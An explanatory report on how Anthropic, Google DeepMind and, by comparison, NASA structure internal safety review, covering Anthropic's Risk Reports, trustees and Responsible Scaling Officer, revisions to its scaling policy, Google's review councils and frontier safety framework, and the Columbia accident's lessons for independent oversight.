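Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The company's specialists assess the dangers and write a draft. Colleagues look for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence, and the company usually asks outside experts for comments. The chief executive and the RSO then receive the report and the criticism, and decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether training or release can go ahead. After approving the report, they must promptly send it, their decision and the internal criticism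 to the directors and the trustees.

Attaching the criticism to the report makes dilution less likely. Suppose the two analysts in the invented case disagreed about a biological attack instead of a cyberattack, since none of the policy's thresholds covers cyberattacks. If the report gave a single estimate of 15 percent, the analyst who believed the risk was 40 percent could object in a comment, and the trustees would receive it.

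The trustees might not notice an important criticism, though. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) is more than 60 pages long, while the summary of the whole report is about four. The policy does not require the chief executive and the RSO to answer the criticism, so a trustee may have to find it and judge it without help. The August report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. This is an inexpensive way to find errors, but the assessment is about whether people can trust models like Claude.

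Anthropic does not produce a Risk Report with each new model. Between reports, the RSO approves the relevant release decisions, and Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. But the policy does not require that analysis to go through the same steps as a Risk Report, so the trustees may have only their regular briefings to rely on.

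Anthropic can take longer to report on models that it uses only internally. A Risk Report published on 1 August may describe the company's models as they stood on 2 July, and the next report may appear on 1 February. Anthropic could therefore start using a model on 3 July and first account for it in a Risk Report seven months later. If Anthropic itself judges that the model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

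### When the argument depends on competitors

The trustees have more power when Anthropic justifies a decision by what its competitors are doing. The policy calls this reasoning marginal risk analysis. Suppose other companies' models already create a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe, and Anthropic's new model would raise it to 11 percent. Anthropic could argue that its model adds little to the danger, and that staying at the forefront lets it do useful safety research.

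If such an argument plays a major role in the decision, the directors and the trustees must explicitly approve the Risk Report. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors, explain how the comparison affected the assessment, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The exception addresses a weakness in the argument. If ten developers each add one percentage point of risk, each can truthfully call its share small, although together they added ten. People outside management are more likely to ask whether everyone is using the same excuse. But the chief executive and the RSO approve the report's reasoning first, and they can avoid the extra votes by concluding that the risk is acceptable in absolute terms. The policy therefore gives them a reason to describe the absolute risk as lower than they believe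 it is.

The directors also need only consult the trustees before changing the policy, so the trustees' right of approval depends on their influence over the board.

### How staff and outsiders can object

Under version 3.4, at least 200 employees must receive the full Risk Report, and all staff with regular clearance get a minimally redacted version. Previously, all of those staff were entitled to the full report. Anthropic explained that some information had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. With 200 readers, it is still hard to publish a misleading version unnoticed, if the group includes people who might disagree with it. The policy does not specify who chooses the readers.

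Employees can report suspected violations of the policy, anonymously if they wish, to the RSO or to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. They can take complaints about the RSO to a director. The directors receive quarterly updates on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate. The procedure covers only breaches of the policy, so an evaluator who thinks the RSO followed every rule but misjudged the evidence cannot use it.

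Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. Its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) lists several lapses that it disclosed in October 2024. For example, it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, and some tests had omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. The change may have been sensible, but Anthropic had assessed its own breach and then relaxed the rule it had broken, which suggests why an outside review is useful.

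An Anthropic researcher resigned in protest in September 2026. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement agreements that could discourage former employees from raising safety concerns in public, so a researcher who leaves should not have to risk a large sum of money to speak, as Daniel Kokotajlo did when he left OpenAI.

Since version 3.2, adopted in April 2026, the trustees have been able to request an outside review of any Risk Report. They must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. Reviewers get a nearly complete report within a week after the directors and trustees receive it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise criticize the company freely. The chief executive and the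 RSO have normally made their decision by the time reviewers comment, so a reviewer is more likely to influence the next one. Anthropic says it hopes reviews will be finished before the directors and trustees consider the report.

### One officer with several jobs

The Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, interprets it, approves training and release decisions under it, checks major contracts against it, and receives complaints that someone has broken it. A government would divide these tasks among several offices.

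There is a case for combining technical expertise and decision-making authority in the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). An RSO with both can read the evaluations instead of relying on the evaluators' reputation, and can act on them. Evaluators also know whom they have to convince.

When the evidence is ambiguous, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has to satisfy both the evaluators, who need someone willing to delay a launch over a doubtful result, and the chief executive, who needs someone who can make the policy workable. A single officer's decision also shows less of the uncertainty behind it than a committee's vote. If a committee splits 4 to 3, the directors can see that the case was close, but an RSO signs the same approval whether barely convinced or certain.

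The policy does not specify what happens if the RSO and the chief executive disagree, or who can dismiss the RSO. If the chief executive can, the RSO's power to withhold approval may last only until the first serious dispute. Requiring the directors to approve a dismissal would give the RSO some of the protection that the EPA's advisers lack.

The RSO may also have a large financial interest in the company. Jared Kaplan, who took over the role in October 2024 and held it during the decision on Claude Opus 4, is one of Anthropic's seven co-founders. Each co-founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the November 2026 offer price of $83, these shares were worth about $20 billion. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which weakens the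 personal financial incentive, though a founder may care about the company's success for other reasons.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with safeguards it called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The company's policy required these safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They included programs that block dangerous requests and answers, rewards for people who find ways around those programs, and stronger protection for the model's weights.

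Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had this ability, but it could no longer rule it out. Since October 2024 the policy had required the company to make a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. If the chief executive and the RSO were not convinced, they had to treat the model as dangerous. Under this rule, a disagreement between two competent analysts would be a reason to add safeguards, whereas in the invented case it was relegated to an annex.

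Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the range of threats the ASL-3 security standard had to cover, describing the change as a minor revision to a footnote. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 of the policy, effective 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

The company argued that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than from theft. It added that few employees could steal the model. These points are reasonable, but an employee who stole the weights and posted them online would also give many people an unguarded model. The argument therefore depends on how unlikely such a theft is, which outsiders could not check.

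The timing made the change harder to trust, because Anthropic relaxed the standard just before declaring that it complied. It did publish the change before the release.

The safeguards were ready in time, so the decision did not stop the launch. It is therefore a poor guide to what the chief executive and the RSO would have done if the evidence had shown a need for safeguards that Anthropic did not yet have. The older versions of the policy implied that Anthropic should pause in that case.

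### What version 3.0 gave up and added

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI, compare it with earlier versions:

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | In version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that are not ready in time | Anthropic implied that it would pause, but could relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without similar ones | No general commitment to pause |
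| Theft of a model by a state-level attacker | Anthropic planned to protect future models against it | Anthropic recommends such protection to the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | At the lower of two thresholds, Anthropic had to show that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Anthropic keeps one, higher threshold and recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety |
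| Assessment of risk | Anthropic reported on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports also assess overall risk, including from some internal models |
| Future safety work | Anthropic set broad standards for later models | A public roadmap lists specific goals that do not bind the company |

Anthropic's main reason was that one company cannot make the industry safe by itself. If it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. A second reason, which Williams and Freund also report, was that the company had an incentive to find that its models had not crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force it to pause.

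Williams and Freund think the loss of the pause commitment makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks. Some people also lost trust in the company because it had let them believe the commitment was binding. Williams and Freund initially reacted negatively to the new version but came to see it more positively, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They still worried that the company would largely judge its own progress, and suggested requiring the directors to approve releases of models above a certain level of capability.

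The argument about honesty has some merit, but the change also weakened the RSO. Under the old policy, an RSO who wanted a delay could tell the chief executive that the company had publicly promised one. Now the RSO often has to convince the chief executive that a delay is justified, possibly while a competitor is preparing a launch.

The rewrite, like the change in May 2025, came at an awkward time. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower threshold for automated research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 abolished that threshold. Anthropic may have been right on both occasions, since companies often discover that a rule is badly designed only when they try to apply it. But evaluators have less reason to produce an unwelcome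 result if the rule that gives the result consequences may soon change. Anthropic could remove the suspicion by applying a relaxed rule only to models it has not yet started testing.

Version 3.1, released in April, clarified that Anthropic may still pause whenever it considers this appropriate.

### A threshold reached on a forecast

Anthropic can reach the remaining threshold for automated AI research in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress could double, so that the company makes two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, AI development normally advances ninefold in a year, so doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold advance (9 × 9). The doubling counts only if automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

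*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the August Risk Report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR reviewed the unredacted text of this part of the report and calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would be about a 76-fold advance, just short of 81-fold. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not.

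The public wording was accurate, but it would have been equally accurate for a factor of 1.2. METR's outside review exposed this dilution, but METR published the review on 5 November, at least nine weeks after the report.

Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus for its share listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. In the safety report for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, the company said it did not think this model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the prospectus concerned the company's research as a whole and the safety report concerned a single model. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

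Anthropic declared that its research as a whole had met the threshold before any single model had, which supports the claim that version 3.0 made such admissions easier, partly because they have fewer consequences. The policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed this threshold. Anthropic has not named such a model, so it is unclear whether the requirement applies. The trustees could settle the matter by requesting a review anyway.

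### Who the trustees are and how they gain office

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that their main power comes from a special class of shares, which let them elect more directors over time. They can now appoint and remove four of the seven directors.

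In October 2026, the trust had four trustees and one empty seat. Lichtenberg names the trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Bernanke joined in June and Stubbs in October.

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, which makes it hard for executives to fill the trust with allies. But Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this might preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence, and called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

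Other rules may limit whom the trustees can choose. In early October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, noted that the trust agreement was not public, nor was a separate voting agreement that might restrict how the trust appoints directors.

None of the four trustees built a career in AI research. They can ask good questions about evidence and institutions, and Stubbs belongs to a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security. But they would probably struggle to notice that an evaluation had failed to bring out a model's full abilities. Their power to bring in outside reviewers partly makes up for this.

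The trustees can also comment publicly on the company's work. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress on five goals, the first of which is to solve the technical problems of AI safety, and ends with a commentary from the trust. Anthropic plans to publish such a report every year, which will give the trustees a regular opportunity to disagree with the company in public, though a yearly commentary comes too late to affect most release decisions.

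### Appointing directors instead of blocking releases

If the trustees learn on a Monday that Anthropic will release a model that Friday and think the evidence is too weak, they can call the directors they appointed. They can request an outside review, which normally takes about a month. They can also replace directors, and the new board could order a delay or dismiss the chief executive. But the policy gives the trustees no power to stop the release themselves unless the case for it depends heavily on competitors' risks.

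The decision might not even reach the directors. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen anything in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly required deferring to the board on such questions.

One argument for this arrangement is that directors know more about the company than trustees do, and can judge how much a delay would hurt it. Executives may also be more careful because they know the trustees choose most of the board, even if the trustees never intervene. But replacing directors is a drastic response to one doubtful release. OpenAI's directors took a similarly drastic step when they fired Sam Altman in 2023, and he was soon reinstated. A right to delay a release for two weeks while a reviewer checks the evidence would be more useful in an ordinary dispute.

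The trustees have not always maintained their majority on the board either. Jay Kreps, a director they had appointed, resigned in May 2026, and loops reported that his seat was still empty on 7 October. For at least four months, the trust's three remaining appointees could not outvote the three other directors, who included the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The chief executive has the deciding vote in a tie, unless he has a conflict of interest.

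### The share listing

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the share offering and an accompanying private sale. Several of its suppliers bought shares, including Google (about $10 billion) and Broadcom (about $1 billion).

Outside investors have little say in how the company is run. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that gives the co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not appoint. Lichtenberg reports that Google and Amazon mainly hold non-voting shares. Shareholders therefore cannot vote the founders out, whether they want faster or slower releases, so the trust is the main check on the founders.

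Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Employees receive a special class of shares with votes on limited matters, which in principle gives technical staff some formal power over the company that they usually lack. But their other shares now have a market price that a delayed release could lower.

The founders' special share disappears once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, but the trust's share does not expire. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

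On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Under the policy, the chief executive and the RSO can decide when to resume. If their reasons depend heavily on what competitors have released in the meantime, the directors and the trustees must also approve the Risk Report.

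## Google's review bodies, from outside panels to internal councils

Anthropic lets outside trustees appoint most of its directors. Google set up or promised three outside panels for its AI work between 2014 and 2019, but none became a lasting check. Google's executives and staff now review its models in councils and forums that the company only partly describes. These reviewers can see more of the evidence than most outside advisers could, but the public has little way of knowing what they decide.

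### An ethics board with no published members

When Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in January 2014, it agreed to the founders' request for an ethics board to oversee how Google used their technology. According to later press reports, an agreement would have given this board control over any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. The board also reportedly met in 2015 at Elon Musk's company SpaceX, months before Musk helped found OpenAI.

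Google never published the board's members, rules or decisions, so outsiders do not know what information it received, whether it reviewed any project, or when and why it stopped meeting. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more legal independence from Google. Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting it.

### Reviewers who could publish

DeepMind was more open about its health business, which built Streams, an app that warned hospital staff about patients with signs of kidney injury. In 2016 it appointed nine unpaid Independent Reviewers to examine the business in the public interest. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired the panel, which included Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*. The reviewers could question staff, look at the company's work and commission outside experts, and they published a report each year.

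In their first report, in July 2017, the reviewers criticized DeepMind's original data agreement with the Royal Free hospital trust in London as unclear. Two days earlier, the UK's data protection regulator had found that the trust broke the law by giving DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients. In their second report, in June 2018, the reviewers pressed DeepMind to explain its business model and its relationship with Google.

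That November, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google's new health division. DeepMind closed the panel because it had designed the panel for a British business, not for part of a global one. The point about its design was fair, but patients had the most reason to want independent reviewers when Google was taking over the app. The reviewers' independence depended on DeepMind, which had chosen them and could dissolve the panel.

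### A council that never met

Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Its eight members included academics, a former diplomat and the head of a drone company. They were to advise on difficult questions under Google's AI Principles, such as facial recognition. Google planned to hold four meetings that year and publish a summary of the discussions.

Thousands of employees signed a petition against one council member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met, received any evidence or given any advice. Google said the council could not function as intended in the current environment.

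Google had presented the council's range of views as a strength, but many employees thought the choice of James made the whole process illegitimate. The council might not have been much use even without the dispute, because eight people with other jobs could hardly have understood all of Google's AI work in four meetings. The health reviewers had a much narrower subject and more than two years to learn about it.

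### Two councils inside DeepMind

Google DeepMind, which Google formed in 2023 by merging DeepMind with another of its AI groups, has two internal safety councils, which it described in April 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council, which analyses the risks of artificial general intelligence and recommends safety measures. It works with the Responsibility and Safety Council, then co-chaired by the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and Helen King, who led the division's responsibility work. In a December post on its partnership with the UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that the second council monitors emerging risks and reviews ethics and safety assessments.

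These chairs have advantages the outside panels lacked. Legg has worked on AI for decades and can question evaluators about their methods, and a chief operating officer can get an answer from almost any team. But both councils belong to the organization whose models they review.

Outsiders can learn little about the councils' powers from Google's safety framework. Its main capability thresholds, the Critical Capability Levels, cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. Evaluators set alert thresholds slightly below these levels to warn that a model may reach one before its next assessment. When a model reaches a critical level, staff must write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

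Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) named both councils. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) removed the names, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) did not restore them:

| Version | Who reviews the risk | Which releases need approval |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, February 2025 | Bodies "such as" the two councils and Google's Trust & Compliance Council approve the response plan when a model passes an alert threshold; an unnamed body judges the safety case | General release of a model at a critical level for misuse |
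| 3.0, September 2025 | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" judges the safety case | Any external release of a model at a critical level, and large-scale internal use if the level concerns AI research |
| 3.1, April 2026 | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable | External release of a model at a critical level or at a new, lower "tracked" level, and high-risk internal use if the level concerns AI research or misalignment |

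The current framework therefore does not refer any matter to either council by name. One of them may still be the unnamed governance function, but readers cannot tell. Version 2.0 listed the councils only as examples, joined by "and/or", so it did not guarantee either one a role in any particular case. It did assign the AGI Safety Council to periodically review how the company applied the framework. Version 3.1 mentions only "appropriate corporate governance bodies", which review updates to the framework and an assessment of whether Google has followed it.

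Version 2.0 also stated that the company might pause a model's release or further development until adequate safeguards were in place. The later versions omit this but keep the aim of preventing the release of models with unacceptable risks.

### Who approves and who can overrule

The published descriptions give the councils both approval and advisory roles. In February 2025 they were among the bodies that could approve response plans, but two months later Google DeepMind described the AGI Safety Council as making recommendations. A different group may decide on releases. Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) states that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". This forum may be the "governance function" in the framework, but neither document links the two.

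The same report describes an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The council advises management and Alphabet's board on long-term opportunities and risks, including technical safety. The directors on it are the nearest equivalent to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, but Google does not say the council can stop a release.

The framework's governance section is a single paragraph stating that Google has allocated responsibilities clearly and has "escalation procedures". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a GovAI researcher, welcomes the new version's earlier thresholds and stronger security but objects that this paragraph leaves out who can block a release and what happens when internal teams disagree. The paragraph also leaves out who can overrule the governance function. Executives above its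 members presumably can, as in any company, but the framework doesn't require them to record their reasons or tell Alphabet's directors.

In the hypothetical cyberattack case, the governance function would decide whether a risk of 10 to 40 percent was acceptable. Google's framework, like OpenAI's, sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. The governance function could also consider that similar models from other companies had weaker safeguards. Unlike Anthropic's policy, Google's framework doesn't require extra approval when a decision relies heavily on a comparison with other companies' models.

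The leadership above this structure changed in August 2026. Demis Hassabis, who had run DeepMind since co-founding it, moved from chief executive to a chairman role, and Koray Kavukcuoglu began running it from California, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed three release deadlines in recent months, and that employees thought the changes pulled DeepMind closer to the rest of Google. A review forum's job is harder when a model is already late, and its members need to know whether the new leadership will support another delay.

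### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its missing model card

The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 is a good test of what outsiders can learn about an internal review. Google called the model its most capable yet and within days offered it to free users of its chatbot. It did not publish a model card, the document that summarizes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported that critics saw this as breaking commitments Google had made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google did not tell Fortune whether it had given the model to government evaluators.

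Google explained that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. It published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the card "meager". Google told Fortune that it would publish a fuller report "once per model family". Bankston worried that specialized versions, such as those for cybersecurity, might then be released without their own test results, although they can behave very differently from the original model. Google published a more detailed version of the card on 28 April.

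In late August, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter organized by the campaign group PauseAI. They accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it made at the 2024 summit in Seoul, where companies promised to be open about their safety testing and outsiders' role in it. The signatories asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and to name its outside testers. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous checks by the UK's AI Security Institute and others.

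The parliamentarians complained about publication, and Google replied mostly about testing. They could both be right, since a company can test a model carefully and still publish the results too late for anyone to question the release. A late model card is therefore only weak evidence that Google skipped its review. Suppose an outsider is 90 percent sure that Google reviewed a model, and expects a late card after 30 percent of proper reviews and 90 percent of skipped ones. A late card should lower the outsider's confidence only to 75 percent (0.27 / 0.36).

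It is unclear from the framework whether a council had to review the model before release. Under version 2.0, then in force, a governance body had to accept a safety case before "general availability", so an experimental release may have fallen outside the rule even with very many users. The rule also covered only models at a critical level, and Google later reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached one. However, the model had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, so a body such as one of the councils should have approved a response plan. The public does not know which body did so, or whether it did so before the release.

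Version 3.0, published less than a month after the letter, replaced "general availability" with "external deployments". This change closed the gap for experimental releases of models at a critical level, whether or not the letter prompted it. Under Version 3.1, Google may skip the capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the risk.

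### More evidence, but no minutes

Google has since published much more about its tests. It released Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) with the model in November 2025. Before the release, it gave the UK institute early access and obtained assessments from independent evaluators such as Apollo Research. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and has separate sections on outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Experts can now check much of the reasoning behind a release, which they could not do for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025.

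The newest case is less clear. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's strongest model on 28 October, and *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reported that people who defend computer systems got access before anyone else. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list with entries up to 5 November, had none for Carbon, though Google may have published the information elsewhere. Restricting the release of a model that is good at hacking is a sensible precaution, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a public report is due yet.

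### Whether access cost independence

In April 2024, Google moved its Responsible AI research teams into Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", as it explained in *Building for our AI future*. Staff who work beside the developers can hear about a strange result the same day, while a quarterly panel depends on someone to report it.

DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in August that a responsibility team of about 90 people would move from DeepMind to the department that handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarized a Wall Street Journal report. Staff feared losing access to the models and some of their independence, and being less able to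 spot threats.

A team outside DeepMind no longer answers to the people who build the models, which could make it more independent. But a policy department has its own interest in results that reassure legislators. Google's Responsible Innovation team, its main internal watchdog on AI ethics, was also part of global affairs when it lost its leader and Google restructured it in early 2024, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. Google said at the time that the work would continue in a stronger form.

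The move could affect the councils too. In 2024, Google DeepMind advertised a manager's job on its Responsible Development & Innovation team that included running the AGI Safety Council's operations. It is unclear whether that team moved. If it did, staff in the policy department may now prepare the papers for a council of scientists.

The internal councils almost certainly have better access than the outside panels did, and their chairs were well placed to earn technical staff's trust, though there is no public evidence of whether they did. Google lost visible independence by moving review inside, but the health reviewers' example suggests this was avoidable. They had access to DeepMind's work and still criticized it in public, much as OpenAI's embedded assessors are supposed to do now. A frontier model involves more secrets than a hospital app, so Google could not publish everything such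 a panel saw, but it could publish which body approved each release, when, and whether any member objected.

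## Design proposals and legal requirements for internal oversight

Google's reviewers work for the company whose models they review. NASA, the US space agency, organized safety checks on the Space Shuttle in a similar way, and the loss of the shuttle Columbia exposed the weakness of that arrangement. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven crew members. Insulating foam had hit its left wing during launch 16 days earlier, and engineers had worried about the damage while the crew was still in orbit.

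### Who controlled safety at NASA

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the Columbia accident as the foam strike. It found that the shuttle programme controlled engineering, safety, cost and schedule. The programme "bought" safety services from NASA's centres, so it decided how much checking it wanted, and the safety staff depended for their livelihoods on the managers they were checking. One official handled safety for the programme, the Johnson Space Center and headquarters at the same time, and also ran a pre-launch safety review that covered their own work.

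Concerns got lost in this system even though nobody set out to hide them. A team of engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, which might have shown the damage. Programme managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without them. Their analysis relied on a computer model meant for debris about 400 times smaller, but the mismatch appeared only at the bottom of a slide. A 40-minute briefing on the analysis was cut to a three-minute item for the managers running the mission, and emails from worried engineers never reached those managers. NASA had both dilution and an information gap.

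NASA had heard similar criticism before. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission asked for an independent safety office with direct authority. NASA created the office, but safety staff across the agency still depended on other programmes for money, and programme managers controlled their budgets. Reviewers criticized this lack of independence again in 1990, 1999 and 2002.

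### A separate authority and a right to dissent

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations* called for an independent Technical Engineering Authority to set the shuttle's technical standards, decide which events counted as anomalies and verify that each launch was ready. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost". "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, as Warwick reported on the aviation site FlightGlobal.

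The authority would also have sole power to waive technical standards. This mattered because NASA had listed 4,222 possible failures that could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had gone unreviewed for ten years. At an AI developer, the equivalent is the power to declare that a model needs no review, which was the subject of the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo at OpenAI.

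The investigators took their model partly from the US Navy, whose reactor programme separates the people responsible for the safety rules from the managers who run projects. The programme had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The investigators also cited the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the Air Force. Those rockets failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. Independent checking may explain only part of that gap, since the two groups of launches probably differed in other ways, and the investigators chose these organizations because they had succeeded.

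NASA adopted the principle but divided the job among three technical authorities: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explains that their staff answer to a separate chain of command from programme managers. If the two sides disagree, the dispute rises one level at a time in both chains. In 2018, fifteen years after the accident, NASA decided to keep its existing model of independent funding, but its *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan Decision Memo* (2018) also told officials to identify a minimum core of independently funded posts and look for gaps.

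Individual NASA employees can use a procedure called formal dissent, known until 2020 as a dissenting opinion. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* requires that the objection have a sound rationale, that the employee consider it important enough for higher management to review, and that the employee specifically ask NASA to record and resolve it. "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it" does not qualify. According to NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023), a dissent can go up to the Administrator, the head of the agency, and the technical authorities are responsible for guiding it through the process.

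Under NASA's procedure, the analyst in the invented cyberattack case who estimated a 40 percent risk could have filed a dissent, and a senior manager would have had to answer it, which an annex does not require. But someone has to be willing to start the procedure, and the engineers who worried about Columbia mostly raised their concerns only with colleagues. NASA's Administrator, much like a chief executive, is also responsible for both safety and the launch schedule, so an AI developer that copied the procedure should let a dissent continue past the chief executive to the directors.

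### Designing an ethics board

NASA's technical authorities are employees, but a company could also appoint a separate board. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the design into choices about the board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. Its definition of an ethics board includes both committees of employees and outside panels.

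The legal structure affects most of the other choices. Members of an internal board can get information easily, but they may suffer for giving unwelcome advice, and management can disband the board. An outside board can sign a contract that makes its decisions binding, but it depends on the company for much of its evidence. When Schuett and colleagues wrote their paper, only Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, could make binding decisions. Meta funded the board several years in advance through a trust, with an annual budget of $20 million.

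That arrangement would be harder to apply to AI releases. Meta can restore a deleted post months later, but a developer cannot take back a model once it has published the weights. Even if a contract makes the board's decisions binding, a company that ignores one risks only liability for breach of contract.

A company can bypass an advisory board even more easily. Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board. Nine of the board's 11 members resigned in 2022, and the board effectively stopped operating. To protect members who stay and disagree, Schuett and colleagues recommend limits on removal that the EPA's air-quality advisers do not have. A company could remove a member only by a special majority and for a serious reason, such as breaking a code of conduct, and never for the substance of a decision.

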